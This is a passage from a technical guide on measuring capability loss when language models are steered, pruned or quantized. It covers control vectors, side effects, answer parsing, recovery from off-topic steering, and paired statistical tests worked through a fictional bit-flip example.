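| Norm-matched | 0.001 | 96% |
| Label-shuffled | 0.001 | 72% |
| KL-matched | 0.003 | 84% |

On average, none of the controls changed the behaviour, so neither the size of the push nor general disruption explains the effect. "Nearly all" means that the effect of steering exceeded the 97.5th percentile of the controls, or roughly at least 19 of the 20. The KL match succeeded for 82% of the attempted controls for Mistral and over 99% for the other models.

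The 72% may come from how shuffling works rather than from a real weakness. If every pair of answers gave exactly the same difference, random swaps would leave a shortened copy of the steering vector, pointing either forwards or backwards. Rescaling would restore its full length, so about half of the controls would be the steering vector itself and the rest would be its reverse. Real pairs differ, but a shuffled vector can still point partly along the behaviour in either direction, so single controls can have a large effect even when the average is close to zero.

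All these comparisons measure the target behaviour, so they don't show why accuracy fell, which a robustness test needs to establish. Measuring MMLU accuracy with the same control vectors would help. If a random vector of equal length reduced accuracy as much, the cause would be the vector's length, and a shorter one might solve the problem. If only the steering vector reduced accuracy, its direction would probably overlap with something the model needs for the test.

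Some evidence supports the second explanation. Yang and colleagues found that a few weak steering vectors raised the smaller Gemma-2 model's MMLU accuracy, and that the gain vanished or became a loss when they reversed the vector. A harmless random disturbance should have about the same effect in both directions.

### Abilities outside the budget

The budget limits losses only on the benchmarks it covers. Raj tested the settings chosen under a 3-point budget on two tasks that were not used to choose them. Accuracy on GSM8K, the school word problems, fell by an average of 10.24 points, more than three times the budget. Perplexity on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, rose by an average of 6.63%.

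The GSM8K figure is less precise than it looks. Every setting used the same 64 problems, so a single problem changes a setting's score by 1.6 points, and only 14 of the 56 settings had a confidence interval entirely below zero. The average across settings is better evidence than any single result, but it still depends on those 64 problems.

A larger loss on GSM8K is still plausible. The model has to write out its working on GSM8K, and the software adds the vector again at every token, whereas the three protected benchmarks only require the model to score answers it is given. Damage on both WikiText-2 and GSM8K also tended to grow with relative strength, the vector's length compared with that of the residual stream, with rank correlations of 0.82 and 0.57 respectively.

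Also limiting the loss allowed on GSM8K would protect school mathematics, but not necessarily programming or translation. The researcher should therefore set limits on tests that cover the abilities users will need, and hold back at least one different test to check for damage elsewhere.

The intended change may not carry over to new tasks either. Raj had the models write free answers, which a grader model scored from 0 to 4 for the target behaviour:

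| Behaviour | Steered away | Unsteered | Steered towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | about 2.08 | 1.86 | about 2.08 |

Only sycophancy changed as intended in both directions. Steering away from hallucination appears to have slightly increased it, although the same kind of vector had worked on two-option questions. A retention figure for that vector would show how much ability the model loses for a benefit that users may never see.

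Steering also changes behaviours other than the one it targets. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered three models towards and away from about 50 behaviours each, and a grader model scored every answer on 67 behaviours. Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs of steered and scored behaviours showed a significant side effect, with a median size of 0.20 to 0.25 on a scale from 1 to 4. Random directions changed the scores by only about 0.007, so here too the choice of direction matters far more than the disturbance itself.

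A single pattern, ranging from long, helpful, detailed answers to short ones, explained about 64% of the variation in these side effects. This matters for capability tests because a vector that shortens a model's answers may also cut out the working needed to solve a mathematics problem.

Ong and colleagues found that how closely steering vectors align in direction explained at most 23% of the variation in their side effects. Side effects often depend on which of two behaviours is steered, and a symmetric measure like similarity can't capture that. In Gemma-3-4B, for example, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose its uncertainty more, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Low similarity between a steering vector and a protected ability is therefore a poor reason to leave that ability untested.

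### Steering compared with prompting

An engineer can often change a model's behaviour by prompting it instead of steering it. Yang and colleagues built their test suite, SteerScope, to compare the two approaches. It covers 19 activation steering methods, two kinds of prompting and two kinds of fine-tuning on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Of its 15 metrics, one measures how well the target concept appears in the output, eleven measure side effects, and three measure transfer to other languages and dependence on training data.

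The eleven side-effect metrics are relevance, fluency, MMLU, SuperGLUE (language understanding), easy problems from MATH, IFEval (obeying exact instructions), TruthfulQA, two measures of social bias, harmful answers to jailbreak prompts, and refusals of harmless requests. Yang and colleagues divide each loss by the range of its scale and take the plain average:

composite side effect = (d<sub>1</sub> + d<sub>2</sub> + … + d<sub>11</sub>) / 11

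Improvements count as negative losses. On both models, every activation steering method that expressed the concept more strongly than Prompt Steering also had a larger composite side effect. A-PSR expressed the concept more strongly, but its composite side effect was 0.11 on the smaller model and 0.12 on the larger, equivalent to losing 11% or 12% of the range on every metric.

An average can hide a serious loss. If steering lowered the MATH score by 55 points and changed no other metric, the composite would be 0.05, the same as if every metric fell by 5 points. Gains can also cancel losses. The ranking of methods by refusals of harmless requests correlated weakly or negatively with most of the other rankings, possibly because a model whose answers are getting worse also refuses less. Fewer refusals would count as an improvement in the composite.

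The result also depends on the weight given to each metric. To check this, Yang and colleagues drew a million random sets of weights from each of three distributions and recalculated the composite. They counted how often no other method, at any strength, had both a stronger concept and a smaller composite side effect than Prompt Steering.

| How the weights vary | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
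| Close to equal | 100.00% | 100.00% |
| Any mixture equally likely | 99.83% | 99.92% |
| Most weight on a few metrics | 88.61% | 92.07% |

The finding is reliable for readers who care about all eleven metrics to some degree. It is weaker for those who care about only one or two, since some steering methods did better than Prompt Steering on particular abilities. The separate scores are more useful to those readers. "Unbeaten" is also a modest claim, because a gentler method that expressed the concept more weakly and had fewer side effects would be unbeaten too. Steering can also express a concept more strongly than this prompt did.

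The set-up may have favoured prompting. Yang and colleagues applied every single-layer method at layer 20, which is 77% of the way through the smaller Gemma model and 48% through the larger. Raj found the best layers between 35 and 52% of the way through three models and between 63 and 70% in the fourth, so layer 20 may have been too late in the smaller Gemma. The task itself also caused part of the loss of relevance, because the training examples include the concept even where it doesn't fit the question. However, Prompt Steering received a similar instruction and lost much less relevance.

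A prompt isn't always an adequate substitute for steering. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) use steering to restore honesty in a model whose instructions tell it to deceive the user. They attribute much of steering's poor performance compared with prompting to unsuitable training data and badly chosen layers.

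### Why studies disagree about MMLU

In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) conclude that steering leaves general abilities virtually unchanged, with the largest changes in accuracy typically below 5%. But Herbster and colleagues found that ordinary honesty steering lowered Llama-3.3-70B's performance on MMLU and on two tests of written answers.

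The reassuring result is weaker than its summary suggests. Li and colleagues steered six models towards and away from three behaviours, which gives six steered MMLU scores per model:

| Model | Unsteered MMLU | Steered MMLU, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 66.6% | 66.5–67.1% |
| Gemma 7B | 22.0% | 22.0% every time |
| Llama 2 7B | 59.6% | 51.1–56.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 46.1% | 42.9–58.4% |
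| Qwen2.5 14B | 78.2% | 75.0–78.4% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 82.7% | 81.1–81.4% |

Llama 2 lost accuracy in all six runs. The largest loss was 8.5 points, which leaves a chance-corrected retention of 75%. Gemma's clean score was below the 25% expected from guessing, so it had no above-chance accuracy to lose. The 7-billion-weight Qwen model's clean score was 20 points below that of the 3-billion-weight version, which suggests a problem with the clean run, such as answers in the wrong format. Its gain of up to 12.3 points under steering is therefore more likely to come from correcting that problem than from new knowledge.

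On TriviaQA, the other benchmark, all four Qwen models kept the same score, to a tenth of a point, in every steered run. Even a mild perturbation normally flips a few answers, so the vector may never have affected these answers. The best remaining support for the claim that steering does little harm is therefore the MMLU results from three Qwen models.

Steering strength probably explains part of the disagreement with Herbster and colleagues. In both studies, a coefficient of 1 moves the activations by about the average gap between examples with and without the behaviour. Li and colleagues used coefficients up to 1.5 for these tests. Herbster and colleagues used 4 for honesty, because the vector had to overcome an explicit instruction to deceive. The comparison is rough, since the teams measured the gap on different behaviours and at different tokens, and neither gives the relative strength.

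The effect of steering also depends on which tokens receive the vector. Herbster and colleagues raised honesty from 24 to 75 on a 100-point scale when they steered both the prompt and the answer, but only to 38 when they steered the answer alone. Li and colleagues describe their vector as acting on the prompt in one passage and after the prompt in another. If it acted only after the prompt, it would have had little chance to affect a one-letter answer.

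The loss of ability also depends on the steering method. Ordinary steering adds the same vector to every token, even in a chemistry question unrelated to honesty. Herbster and colleagues also tried two selective methods, which use a classifier to draw a boundary between honest and dishonest activations and change only the tokens on the dishonest side. Steer-to-Target-Projection moves all of these tokens to one fixed point well inside the honest region. Steer-to-Mirror-Projection moves each one in proportion to its distance from the boundary.

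Suppose the boundary is at 0, the fixed target is at 5, and a neutral token is at −0.1. The target method moves the token by 5.1. With the coefficient of 4 used for honesty, the mirror method moves it by only 2 × 4 × 0.1 = 0.8. In Llama, the tokens of ordinary test questions lay near or below the honesty boundary, and the target method damaged the model's abilities, but the same method preserved the abilities of Qwen3.6-27B.

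The mirror method preserved abilities best, but on Llama it raised honesty only to 62, compared with 75 for ordinary steering and 77 for the target method. Some of its advantage may come from steering less. To compare the methods fairly, one would adjust the coefficients until all three reached the same honesty score, then compare their losses on MMLU.

Herbster and colleagues limited how much steering could damage the quality of the writing. They chose the coefficient with the best honesty score among those that kept at least 90% of the unsteered model's score for fluency, structure and grammar. Ordinary steering met this condition, scoring 89 against the unsteered model's 95, but still did worse on all three capability tests.

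## Long answers: late errors, broken text and recovery

Most multiple-choice tests stop after one token, so they can't measure what a model does over a thousand-token answer. A perturbed model may choose the right letter and still be unable to write a usable answer. It may drift off the subject, repeat itself until the software cuts it off, or give the right answer in a form that the scoring program can't parse. It may also make a mistake and then correct it.

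### The right option, but no written answer

Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Benchmark Illusion*, pruned Qwen3-8B by setting half of its weights to zero and tested it on the same questions in different formats. They used 200 questions about short passages in each of nine languages, and measured each loss as a share of the accuracy that could be lost in that format. The average loss was 0.21 when the model had to write the answer, 0.10 when the prompt also listed four candidate answers, and 0.05 when the researchers only compared the probabilities of the candidates.

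On 28% of the questions that the original model got right in both formats, the pruned model still chose the right option but no longer wrote the right answer. The share was 12% in English and 50% in Bengali.

Many of these answers were near misses. The correct first token typically ranked third or fourth, but greedy decoding picks only the top-ranked token. When the team sampled ten answers per question and counted a question as solved if any was right, pruning lowered the success rate only from 57.0% to 56.3%. With greedy decoding, pruning lowered accuracy from 46.9% to 37.8%, the loss a user who receives one answer would see.

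The scoring rule may exaggerate the gap, because a written answer counted as correct only if it contained the reference answer. When asked when the Azores were discovered, the original model wrote "Around 1427" and the pruned model wrote "the 15th century". Wen and colleagues treat the second answer as an error, although 1427 is in the 15th century. Adding one worked example to the prompt cut the loss in Arabic from 12.5 points to 1.0, so some of the answers marked wrong may only have been in the wrong form.

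*Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies* (2026) offers one reason why multiple-choice scores survive pruning. The scores depend only on how the model ranks a few option tokens, and pruning changed the probabilities of these tokens much less than those of the model's top-ranked tokens. But pruning can still harm short answers. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026), removing layers lowered a model's accuracy on arithmetic problems with one-digit answers from 96% to 37%, a loss that can't be explained by errors building up over a long text.

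### Text that falls apart

Steering can make a model's writing incoherent while leaving its MMLU score almost unchanged. In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B towards and away from six personas, such as humorous or sycophantic, and had GPT-4.1-mini score the coherence of the answers from 0 to 100. For five of the six personas, MMLU scores fell by at most 0.5%, even at strengths where the text was already incoherent. Scores on IFEval, the instruction-following test, fell modestly, but coherence collapsed at weaker steering. Izawa and colleagues steered only the response tokens, so the steering may have barely affected the one-letter MMLU answers.

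The perplexity of the model's own output is also a poor check, because repetitive text is easy to predict and so gets a low perplexity, which normally indicates good text. *Perturbation, Not Provenance* (2026) discards steered text as destroyed if its perplexity is more than ten times normal, and notes that this rule can't catch repetition.

Longer answers also give errors more chances to occur. Suppose a perturbation has a 0.1% chance of derailing the text at each token, and the model never recovers. A one-token test would show a loss of 0.1%, but for an answer of 1,000 tokens:

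chance of staying on track = 0.999<sup>1,000</sup> ≈ 37%

Real errors aren't independent, because the model reads its own earlier text. For an art installation described in *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon*, Wei, Cayley and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.2-3B continue a sea story from its own last ten passages. A grader model judged 82% of the next passages clean when all ten earlier passages were clean, but 28% when all ten were degenerate. A passage counted as degenerate if it was incoherent, left the story or sounded like a chatbot. The degenerate contexts may also have been harder to continue for other reasons.

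The grader marked 50% of passages as degenerate without steering, and 58% and 65% under two forms of steering, so steering was not the main cause of this decay. A test of long answers therefore needs an undisturbed run of the same length to compare against.

### Loops and cut-off answers

Reasoning models often fail by not stopping. Alimaskina, Rudas and colleagues (2026), in *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models*, rounded the weights of two Qwen3 models to 2 bits and recorded how often the model finished its reasoning within about 32,000 tokens:

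| Model and test | 16-bit accuracy | 2-bit accuracy | 2-bit runs that finished reasoning | 2-bit accuracy with loop rescue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 billion, GSM8K | 95.8% | 93.3% | 99.8% | 93.5% |
| 32 billion, WinoGrande | 88.5% | 77.5% | 98.0% | 78.5% |
| 32 billion, MATH-500 | 93.0% | 65.0% | 84.2% | 73.2% |
| 8 billion, MATH-500 | 92.4% | 17.2% | 23.6% | 74.2% |

On WinoGrande, a test of common sense, nearly all the reasoning ended normally, so most of the lost answers must be ordinary mistakes. On MATH-500, the smaller model usually didn't finish.

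The last column comes from software that looks for loops, defined as the same run of 20 tokens appearing at least four times within 1,024 tokens. If the 2-bit model had given an answer before the loop, the software used that answer. Otherwise, the original 16-bit model solved the problem from the beginning. The 74.2% therefore includes problems that the 16-bit model solved, so it doesn't measure how much ability survived quantization. A robustness test should count only the answers that the 2-bit model found.

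A low token limit can make retention look better than it is. When Alimaskina and colleagues raised the limit from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens on GPQA-Diamond, the larger model's accuracy rose at 16 bits but barely changed at 2 bits, so measured retention fell.

Researchers should record separately whether an answer was correct and whether it ended normally. *Rethinking LLM Pruning via Test-Time Scaling* (2026) explains that a cut-off text may already contain the right answer, and a finished one may be wrong. In two models with half their layers removed, nearly all the answers that ended normally were wrong. The share of cut-off answers can still give an early warning. In *QDA* (2026), where an AI agent searches for good quantization settings, one quantized model hit the length limit on 12 of 191 answers, compared with 3 for the original.

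### When the scoring program can't read the answer

An answer parser is a program that extracts the final answer from a longer text. For GSM8K, *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment* (2026) describes a parser that looks first for a number after four hash signs, then for a number in a LaTeX box, then for the words "the answer is", and finally for the last number in the text. If a parser accepts only the hash signs or only the box, a perturbation that makes the model drop that format can look like a loss of mathematical ability.

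Even on undisturbed models, parser failure rates vary widely by model and test. In *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), a parser found no answer in 97.6% of EuroLLM 1.7B's responses to the harder ARC questions, but it found one in every response from EuroLLM 9B. For the 3-billion-weight Llama 3 model, the failure rate was 8.1% on the same questions and 47.4% on MMLU-Pro.

How unreadable answers are scored can decide the result. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly in the clean run, and the parser can read every answer. When the model is perturbed, the parser finds 56 right answers and 14 wrong ones, and can't read the other 30. A person who checks those 30 finds 18 right answers in an unexpected format and 12 in which the model got stuck in a loop.

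| Treatment of the 30 unreadable answers | Accuracy under perturbation | Retention |
|---|---|---|
| Count them all as wrong | 56% | 70% |
| Count the 18 right ones as right | 74% | 92.5% |
| Leave them out (56 of 70) | 80% | 100% |

Leaving out unreadable answers is the worst choice here because the perturbation made them unreadable. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) leaves them out, but its parser failed on only 1.3% of 500 responses checked by hand, so the choice made little difference. In a perturbation test, the failure rate can rise sharply. Most of the extraction errors in *Evaluating Structured Output Robustness of Small Language Models for Open Attribute-Value Extraction* (2025) came from endless repetition, so an unreadable answer can result from broken text as well as from a changed format.

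A lenient parser can instead count too many answers as correct. If it accepts the last number in the text, it will take an intermediate result from a cut-off solution as the final answer, and this will sometimes be right by luck. *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (2026) therefore keeps the strict score as the result and uses a lenient one only to find out why answers failed. Answers from the undisturbed model also need both scores, because some perturbations, such as random weight changes, improve the format.

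### Separate scores for the attempt, the answer and the text

A long answer can contain more than one attempt. If a model starts badly, stops and begins again, its final answer may be right even though the perturbation damaged its first attempt. The first attempt's score measures that damage, while the final answer's score measures the quality of what the user receives. The difference between the two scores shows how much the model recovered.

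Text quality needs a third score, from a grader that doesn't reward correct content. In *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026), a grader model rated fluency from 0 to 2 based only on the output, without the prompt or the steering strength. The target concept appeared most often at about 0.4 of the strength range, which was also about as far as steering could go before fluency collapsed.

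### How often models recover from steering

In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (ICML 2026), McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues scored attempts separately to test whether models can recover while the steering continues. They gave 38 simple requests, such as how to organize a closet or calculate a probability, to five models: Llama-3.3-70B, Llama-3.1-8B, and the versions of Gemma 2 with 2, 9 and 27 billion weights.

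The steering pushed each answer towards an unrelated topic. The team found suitable directions using sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break activations down into many features, each ideally tied to one recognizable subject. They excluded features that were strongly active in normal answers to the same request, and features with abstract labels. They then added one feature's direction to the residual stream at every token of the answer.

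A fixed steering strength would have barely affected some answers and turned others into nonsense. McKenzie and colleagues therefore calibrated the strength for each feature so that first attempts would average 30 out of 100. Without steering, the models averaged between 87.8 and 91.8. The calibration was approximate, because most answers were either largely on topic or completely derailed. For example, Llama-3.3-70B's first attempts averaged 26.3 rather than 30 in the main experiment.

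A grader model, Claude 4.5 Haiku, divided each answer into attempts and scored each attempt. It counted a new attempt only where the answering model explicitly started over, for example with "Wait, that's not right". In one answer, Llama-3.3-70B was supposed to explain probability but wrote about standing, sitting and lying, which were part of the steering topic. It then wrote that it had made a mistake, and went on to explain probability, though with a stray reference to a law of optics. The first attempt scored 0 and the second 75.

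The main measure is the share of all steered answers that contain a successful explicit recovery:

recovery rate = share of answers with a restart × share of restarts that improve the score

Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 answers, and about 51% of those restarts improved the score, which gives a recovery rate of 3.8%. The other four models restarted in at most 1.2% of answers, and their recovery rates were below 1%. Four other grader models also ranked Llama-3.3-70B first.

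Size may not be the reason. McKenzie and colleagues caution that the models also differ in architecture and training. They steered Llama-3.3-70B 41% of the way through its layers, partly because recovery was easier to interpret there, but steered three of the smaller models about 60% of the way through. The large model therefore had more layers left to counteract the steering.

Separating the two factors shows what each intervention on Llama-3.3-70B changed:

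| Condition | Answers with a restart | Restarts that improved the score | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | 7.4% | 51% | 3.8% |
| Steering, 26 selected features switched off | 5.5% | 51% | 2.8% |
| Steering, 26 random features switched off | 7.9% | 53% | 4.2% |
| Steering, with a self-monitoring prompt | 31.7% | 47% | 14.8% |

The self-monitoring prompt told the model to stop and return to the subject if it noticed it was going off topic. The prompt made restarts 4.3 times as common but no more successful. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on invented examples of self-correction also made restarts more common without changing their success rate.

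The team chose the 26 features because their activity differed between normal pairs of requests and answers and pairs with shuffled answers. Switching these features off reduced recovery by about a quarter, while switching off random features with similar activity didn't reduce it. But about half of the 26 were no more active in off-topic text than in on-topic text, so they don't simply detect when an answer goes off topic. In a check on 20 new requests, recoveries fell from about 12 in 239 answers to 9 in 238, but the check is too small to add much evidence.

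### What triggers a restart

The team found no restarts in 7,892 unsteered answers, so the models don't habitually restart on these requests. But those answers were good and gave the models nothing to correct, so this result doesn't show whether models restart in response to the steering itself or to the off-topic text it produces.

To separate these, McKenzie and colleagues took the first 500 to 2,000 characters of steered, off-topic answers and had Llama-3.3-70B continue them without steering. The model restarted in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, and about 95% of the restarts improved the score. With steering throughout, it restarted in 2% to 3% of its answers to the same requests, and about half of those restarts improved the score. Off-topic text is therefore enough to trigger a restart, and continued steering makes a successful correction less likely.

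A model could also stay on topic after a restart only because it is continuing on-topic text. The team tested this on 447 answers in which a restart had improved the score, using a simpler relevance score. The text after the restart averaged 54.5. When the steered model continued an on-topic opening of the same length, its continuation averaged 30.4, and with no opening it averaged 8.7. Recent on-topic text thus accounts for about half of the 45.8-point improvement.

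McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the rest may come from the wording of the correction or from processes inside the model. Selection may also account for some of it. They chose the 447 answers because the second attempt had gone better than the first, but they didn't select the comparison texts for success.

### What the recovery rate leaves out

A recovery rate of 3.8% has little effect on average performance. Even if every recovery had raised the score from 0 to 100, the average over all answers would have risen by only 3.8 points. Any increase counts as a recovery, so some recoveries may have raised the score by much less than 100 points.

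The recovery rate also doesn't measure how hard it is to push a model off topic. The calibration increases the strength of the push until each model's first attempts fail to the same degree, so a model that withstands twice the push doesn't score higher for it. An answer that never goes off topic can't count as a recovery, but it stays in the denominator. If a third of first attempts scored 90 and the rest scored 0, the average would be 30, but only two thirds of the answers would need repair. A recovery rate of 3.8% over all answers would then be 5.7% of the answers that needed repair.

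The measure also misses silent recovery, in which a model drifts back to the subject without announcing a mistake. McKenzie and colleagues tried a second grader that rated any return to the subject from 0 to 10, and compared its ratings with a person's on 40 answers. The person gave an average of 3.3 to the answers that the grader rated 8 or higher. Some of these answers had never gone off topic, some were entirely in another language, and others stayed slightly off topic throughout. The team therefore left this grader out of its results, and the rate of silent recovery remains unknown.

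### Setting a limit for broken text in advance

When too many answers are broken, the score on the rest is weak evidence about the perturbed model. In *Defense-in-Depth for LLMs* (October 2026), Sharma, Dlugosz and colleagues steered four models towards and away from sycophancy, at ten strengths and with five ways of handling stored information about the user. They called an answer degenerate if it had fewer than 20 characters or failed a test for repetition, and a condition healthy if at most 20% of its answers were degenerate. They reported results for unhealthy conditions but drew no conclusions from them.

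Broken text can be mistaken for successful steering. In a side experiment, steering Llama 3.1 8B away from sycophancy at certain layers seemed to work, but the model was giving bad answers instead of correcting the user. Between 5% and 47% of the output was degenerate, and accuracy was only 3% to 15%.

Researchers have to set the limit on degenerate answers before they see the results. At a strength of 6, the share of degenerate answers from Llama 3.1 8B ranged from 17.6% to 25.6% across the five ways of handling stored information. A limit of 15% would exclude all five, 20% would keep two, and 30% would keep all five. A researcher who already knew the sycophancy scores could choose whichever limit kept the most favourable ones. Sharma and colleagues recorded their rule in the project's repository before any grading began.

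Cut-off answers need to be counted separately from degenerate ones. At a strength of 20, Phi-3.5 Mini reached the 512-token limit in 87% to 92% of its answers, but fewer than 2% were degenerate. Those conditions counted as healthy, although the graders were mostly reading unfinished answers.

Sharma and colleagues left degenerate answers out of their scores, and they acknowledge that the 20% limit is a convention. Even below that limit, the remaining answers may be a biased sample. If 20% of answers are broken and the rest are as accurate as in the clean run, this method gives 100% retention, but the user gets only 80% as many correct answers. In their main comparison, where fewer than 2% of answers were degenerate, counting them changed the rates by less than one point. A test with a capability budget of 3 points must either have a similarly low share of broken answers or count them as wrong.

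## A complete test worked through with numbers

In this fictional test, a team wants to keep a model's weights in memory that uses less power but flips a few random bits each time the model is loaded. The team claims that this damage lowers the model's accuracy by at most three percentage points on four-option questions like those its customers ask.

### The plan

Before the first run, the team writes down the claim, the three-point tolerance, the 1,000 test questions, the random seeds, the scoring rule and the statistical test. It also runs a power analysis to check whether 1,000 questions are enough. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of government AI institutes, recommends a power analysis when choosing a benchmark. If about 10% of answers flip between right and wrong, damage that has no true effect on accuracy will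 pass the team's test about 85% of the time. Damage that lowers true accuracy by two points will pass only 17% of the time, although it is within the tolerance.

The team also plans two checks of the test itself. One is a second clean run, where any apparent loss must be noise or a fault in the set-up. The other is a perturbation known to do harm, which the test should detect. *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (Kaplan, 2026) used both kinds of check. One of its checks was a speed-up method that provably leaves the model's output probabilities unchanged. During development, this check exposed two software defects that would otherwise have looked like changes in quality.

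### The basic scores

The clean model answers 800 of the 1,000 questions correctly. After one load from the new memory, the model gets 60 of those 800 wrong but correctly answers 40 that it had missed, for a total of 780 correct.

| Score | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Change in accuracy | 78% − 80% | −2 points |
| Retention | 780 / 800 | 97.5% |
| Chance-corrected retention | (78 − 25) / (80 − 25) | 96.4% |
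| Right answers lost | 60 / 800 | 7.5% |
| Flips | (60 + 40) / 1,000 | 10% |
| Flips above a rerun floor of 2% | 10% − 2% | 8% |

A floor of 2% is realistic. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) ran an eight-billion-weight Llama model on about 25,000 questions. Repeating the same command flipped 1.3% of the answers, and changing the engine, the type of chip or the number of chips flipped 2.4% to 2.8%.

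### Why the answers must be paired

Another 1,000 questions of the same kind would give a somewhat different loss. The standard error estimates the typical size of this variation. To calculate it, the team gives each question a −1 if the damaged model lost the answer, a +1 if it gained it, and a 0 otherwise. The average is −0.02 and the average square is 0.10, so:

paired standard error = √((0.10 − 0.02²) / 1,000) ≈ 0.010, or 1.0 point

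If the team had only the two totals, it would have to treat them as scores from two separate sets of questions:

unpaired standard error = √((0.80 × 0.20 + 0.78 × 0.22) / 1,000) ≈ 0.018, or 1.8 points

The unpaired figure is larger because it allows for one set of questions being harder than the other, which can't happen here because both runs use the same questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calls the improvement from pairing "free" because it requires no extra runs. Kübler and colleagues estimate that, for typical compressed models, ignoring the pairing makes the error about 2.2 times too large.

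The same two totals can also hide very different evidence. In each row of this table, the clean model gets 800 answers right and the damaged one 780, so the unpaired standard error is always 1.8 points:

| Lost | Gained | Paired standard error | 95% interval for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 0.4 | −2.9 to −1.1 |
| 60 | 40 | 1.0 | −4.0 to 0.0 |
| 120 | 100 | 1.5 | −4.9 to +0.9 |

The interval is the measured change plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Only the interval in the first row excludes a loss of more than three points.

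Researchers can pair answers across conditions only if they save each answer with its question number. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) kept results for 5,000 questions but didn't link them across conditions, so it had to compare averages of three runs. It describes its claim that two conditions are equivalent as suggestive.

### McNemar's test

McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, checks whether a difference between two paired scores could be luck. It ignores the 740 questions that both versions got right and the 160 that both got wrong, since these say nothing about which version is better. If the damage were equally likely to spoil an answer as to correct one, the 100 flips would behave like 100 coin tosses. The test statistic is:

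(lost − gained)² / (lost + gained) = (60 − 40)² / 100 = 4

A standard table converts this into a p-value of 0.046, the probability of a split at least this uneven if losses and gains were equally likely. Calculating that probability exactly, with each loss or gain treated as a coin toss, gives 0.057. Kübler and colleagues recommend an exact one-sided version, which counts only splits with at least 60 losses and gives 0.028. At the usual threshold of 0.05, the loss is significant in the first and third versions but not the second, so the team has to choose a version in the plan.

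The p-value depends on the balance between harmful and helpful flips as well as their total number. Shewale and colleagues report a p-value of 1.00 for the quantized reward model whose 60 harmful and 59 helpful flips nearly cancelled. A larger model had only 48 flips, but 35 of them were harmful, and the p-value was 0.002.

### The test against the tolerance

McNemar's test checks whether there is any loss. The team claims only that the loss is no more than three points, so it needs a non-inferiority test. Medical researchers use this kind of test to show that a cheaper or safer treatment is not much worse than the standard one. The team passes if the whole 95% interval lies above −3 points.

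The result is undecided because the interval runs from −4.0 to 0.0, which includes changes that exceed the tolerance as well as changes within it, such as −2 and −1. If the loss and the flip rate stayed the same, about 3,800 questions would narrow the interval enough to pass. To have an 80% chance of passing when the true loss is two points, the team would need about 7,800.

Some researchers, including Kaplan, use a 90% interval instead. This is the convention for two one-sided tests, a procedure that also checks for gains that are too large. Lakens (2017) explains the procedure for psychologists in *Equivalence Tests*. Here the 90% interval runs from −3.6 to −0.4, so the team would still fail.

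The team must set the tolerance before seeing the result. A team that saw the interval first could declare a tolerance of four points and pass, since the unrounded lower end is −3.96. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) derives its margins from the data but uses them only to state which effects the data exclude, not as proof of equivalence. The tolerance should be based on the intended use, such as how many extra wrong answers the customers would accept.

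A tighter tolerance requires more questions. MLPerf's target of 99% retention would allow this model to lose only 0.8 points. At that tolerance and a flip rate of 10%, a non-inferiority test would need about 12,000 questions to give a perturbation with no true loss an 80% chance of passing. MLPerf requires only that the measured score reach the target, which is a much weaker condition.

### Why "no significant difference" doesn't mean "preserved"

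Suppose the team had used only 100 questions and found six losses and four gains. Retention would again be 97.5%, and the exact two-sided p-value would be 0.75. The team could truthfully report no significant difference, but the interval would run from about −8 to +4 points. A smaller test is less likely to detect a real difference. The interval is also rough with so few questions. *Don’t Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) argues that formulas of this kind fail below a few hundred questions.

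This mistake is also common outside AI. *Using Noninferiority Tests to Evaluate Telemedicine and E-Health Services* reviews 16 articles. Seven of them tested only for a difference, found no significant one, and claimed non-inferiority.

A loss can also be real but small enough to accept. Kübler and colleagues' results include four of the five possible outcomes if we apply a tolerance of 1 point, which we chose for illustration and was not part of their study. The 100-question test above is an example of the fifth, because it neither shows a loss nor settles whether any loss is within tolerance.

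| Model and change | 95% interval for the change | Any loss shown? | Within 1 point? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, 8-bit floating point | −0.3 to +0.4 | No | Yes |
| Llama 70B, 8-bit weights and activations | −0.9 to −0.3 | Yes | Yes |
| Llama 8B, 8-bit KV cache and attention | −1.2 to −0.4 | Yes | Undecided |
| Llama 8B, 4-bit weights | −2.2 to −1.3 | Yes | No |

The first and third versions flipped almost the same share of answers, 8.7% and 9.0%, but only the third had a detectable drop in accuracy. Kübler and colleagues conclude that a fixed limit on flips is a poor test for such a drop.

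### Questions that belong together

The calculations so far assume that the 1,000 questions are independent samples of what customers might ask. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US standards institute NIST in February 2026, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed benchmark from accuracy on the broader range of similar questions, and the two need different intervals. If the team cared only about these 1,000 questions, the only uncertainty would come from variation between runs. The team's claim is about customers' questions in general, so it needs the wider interval.

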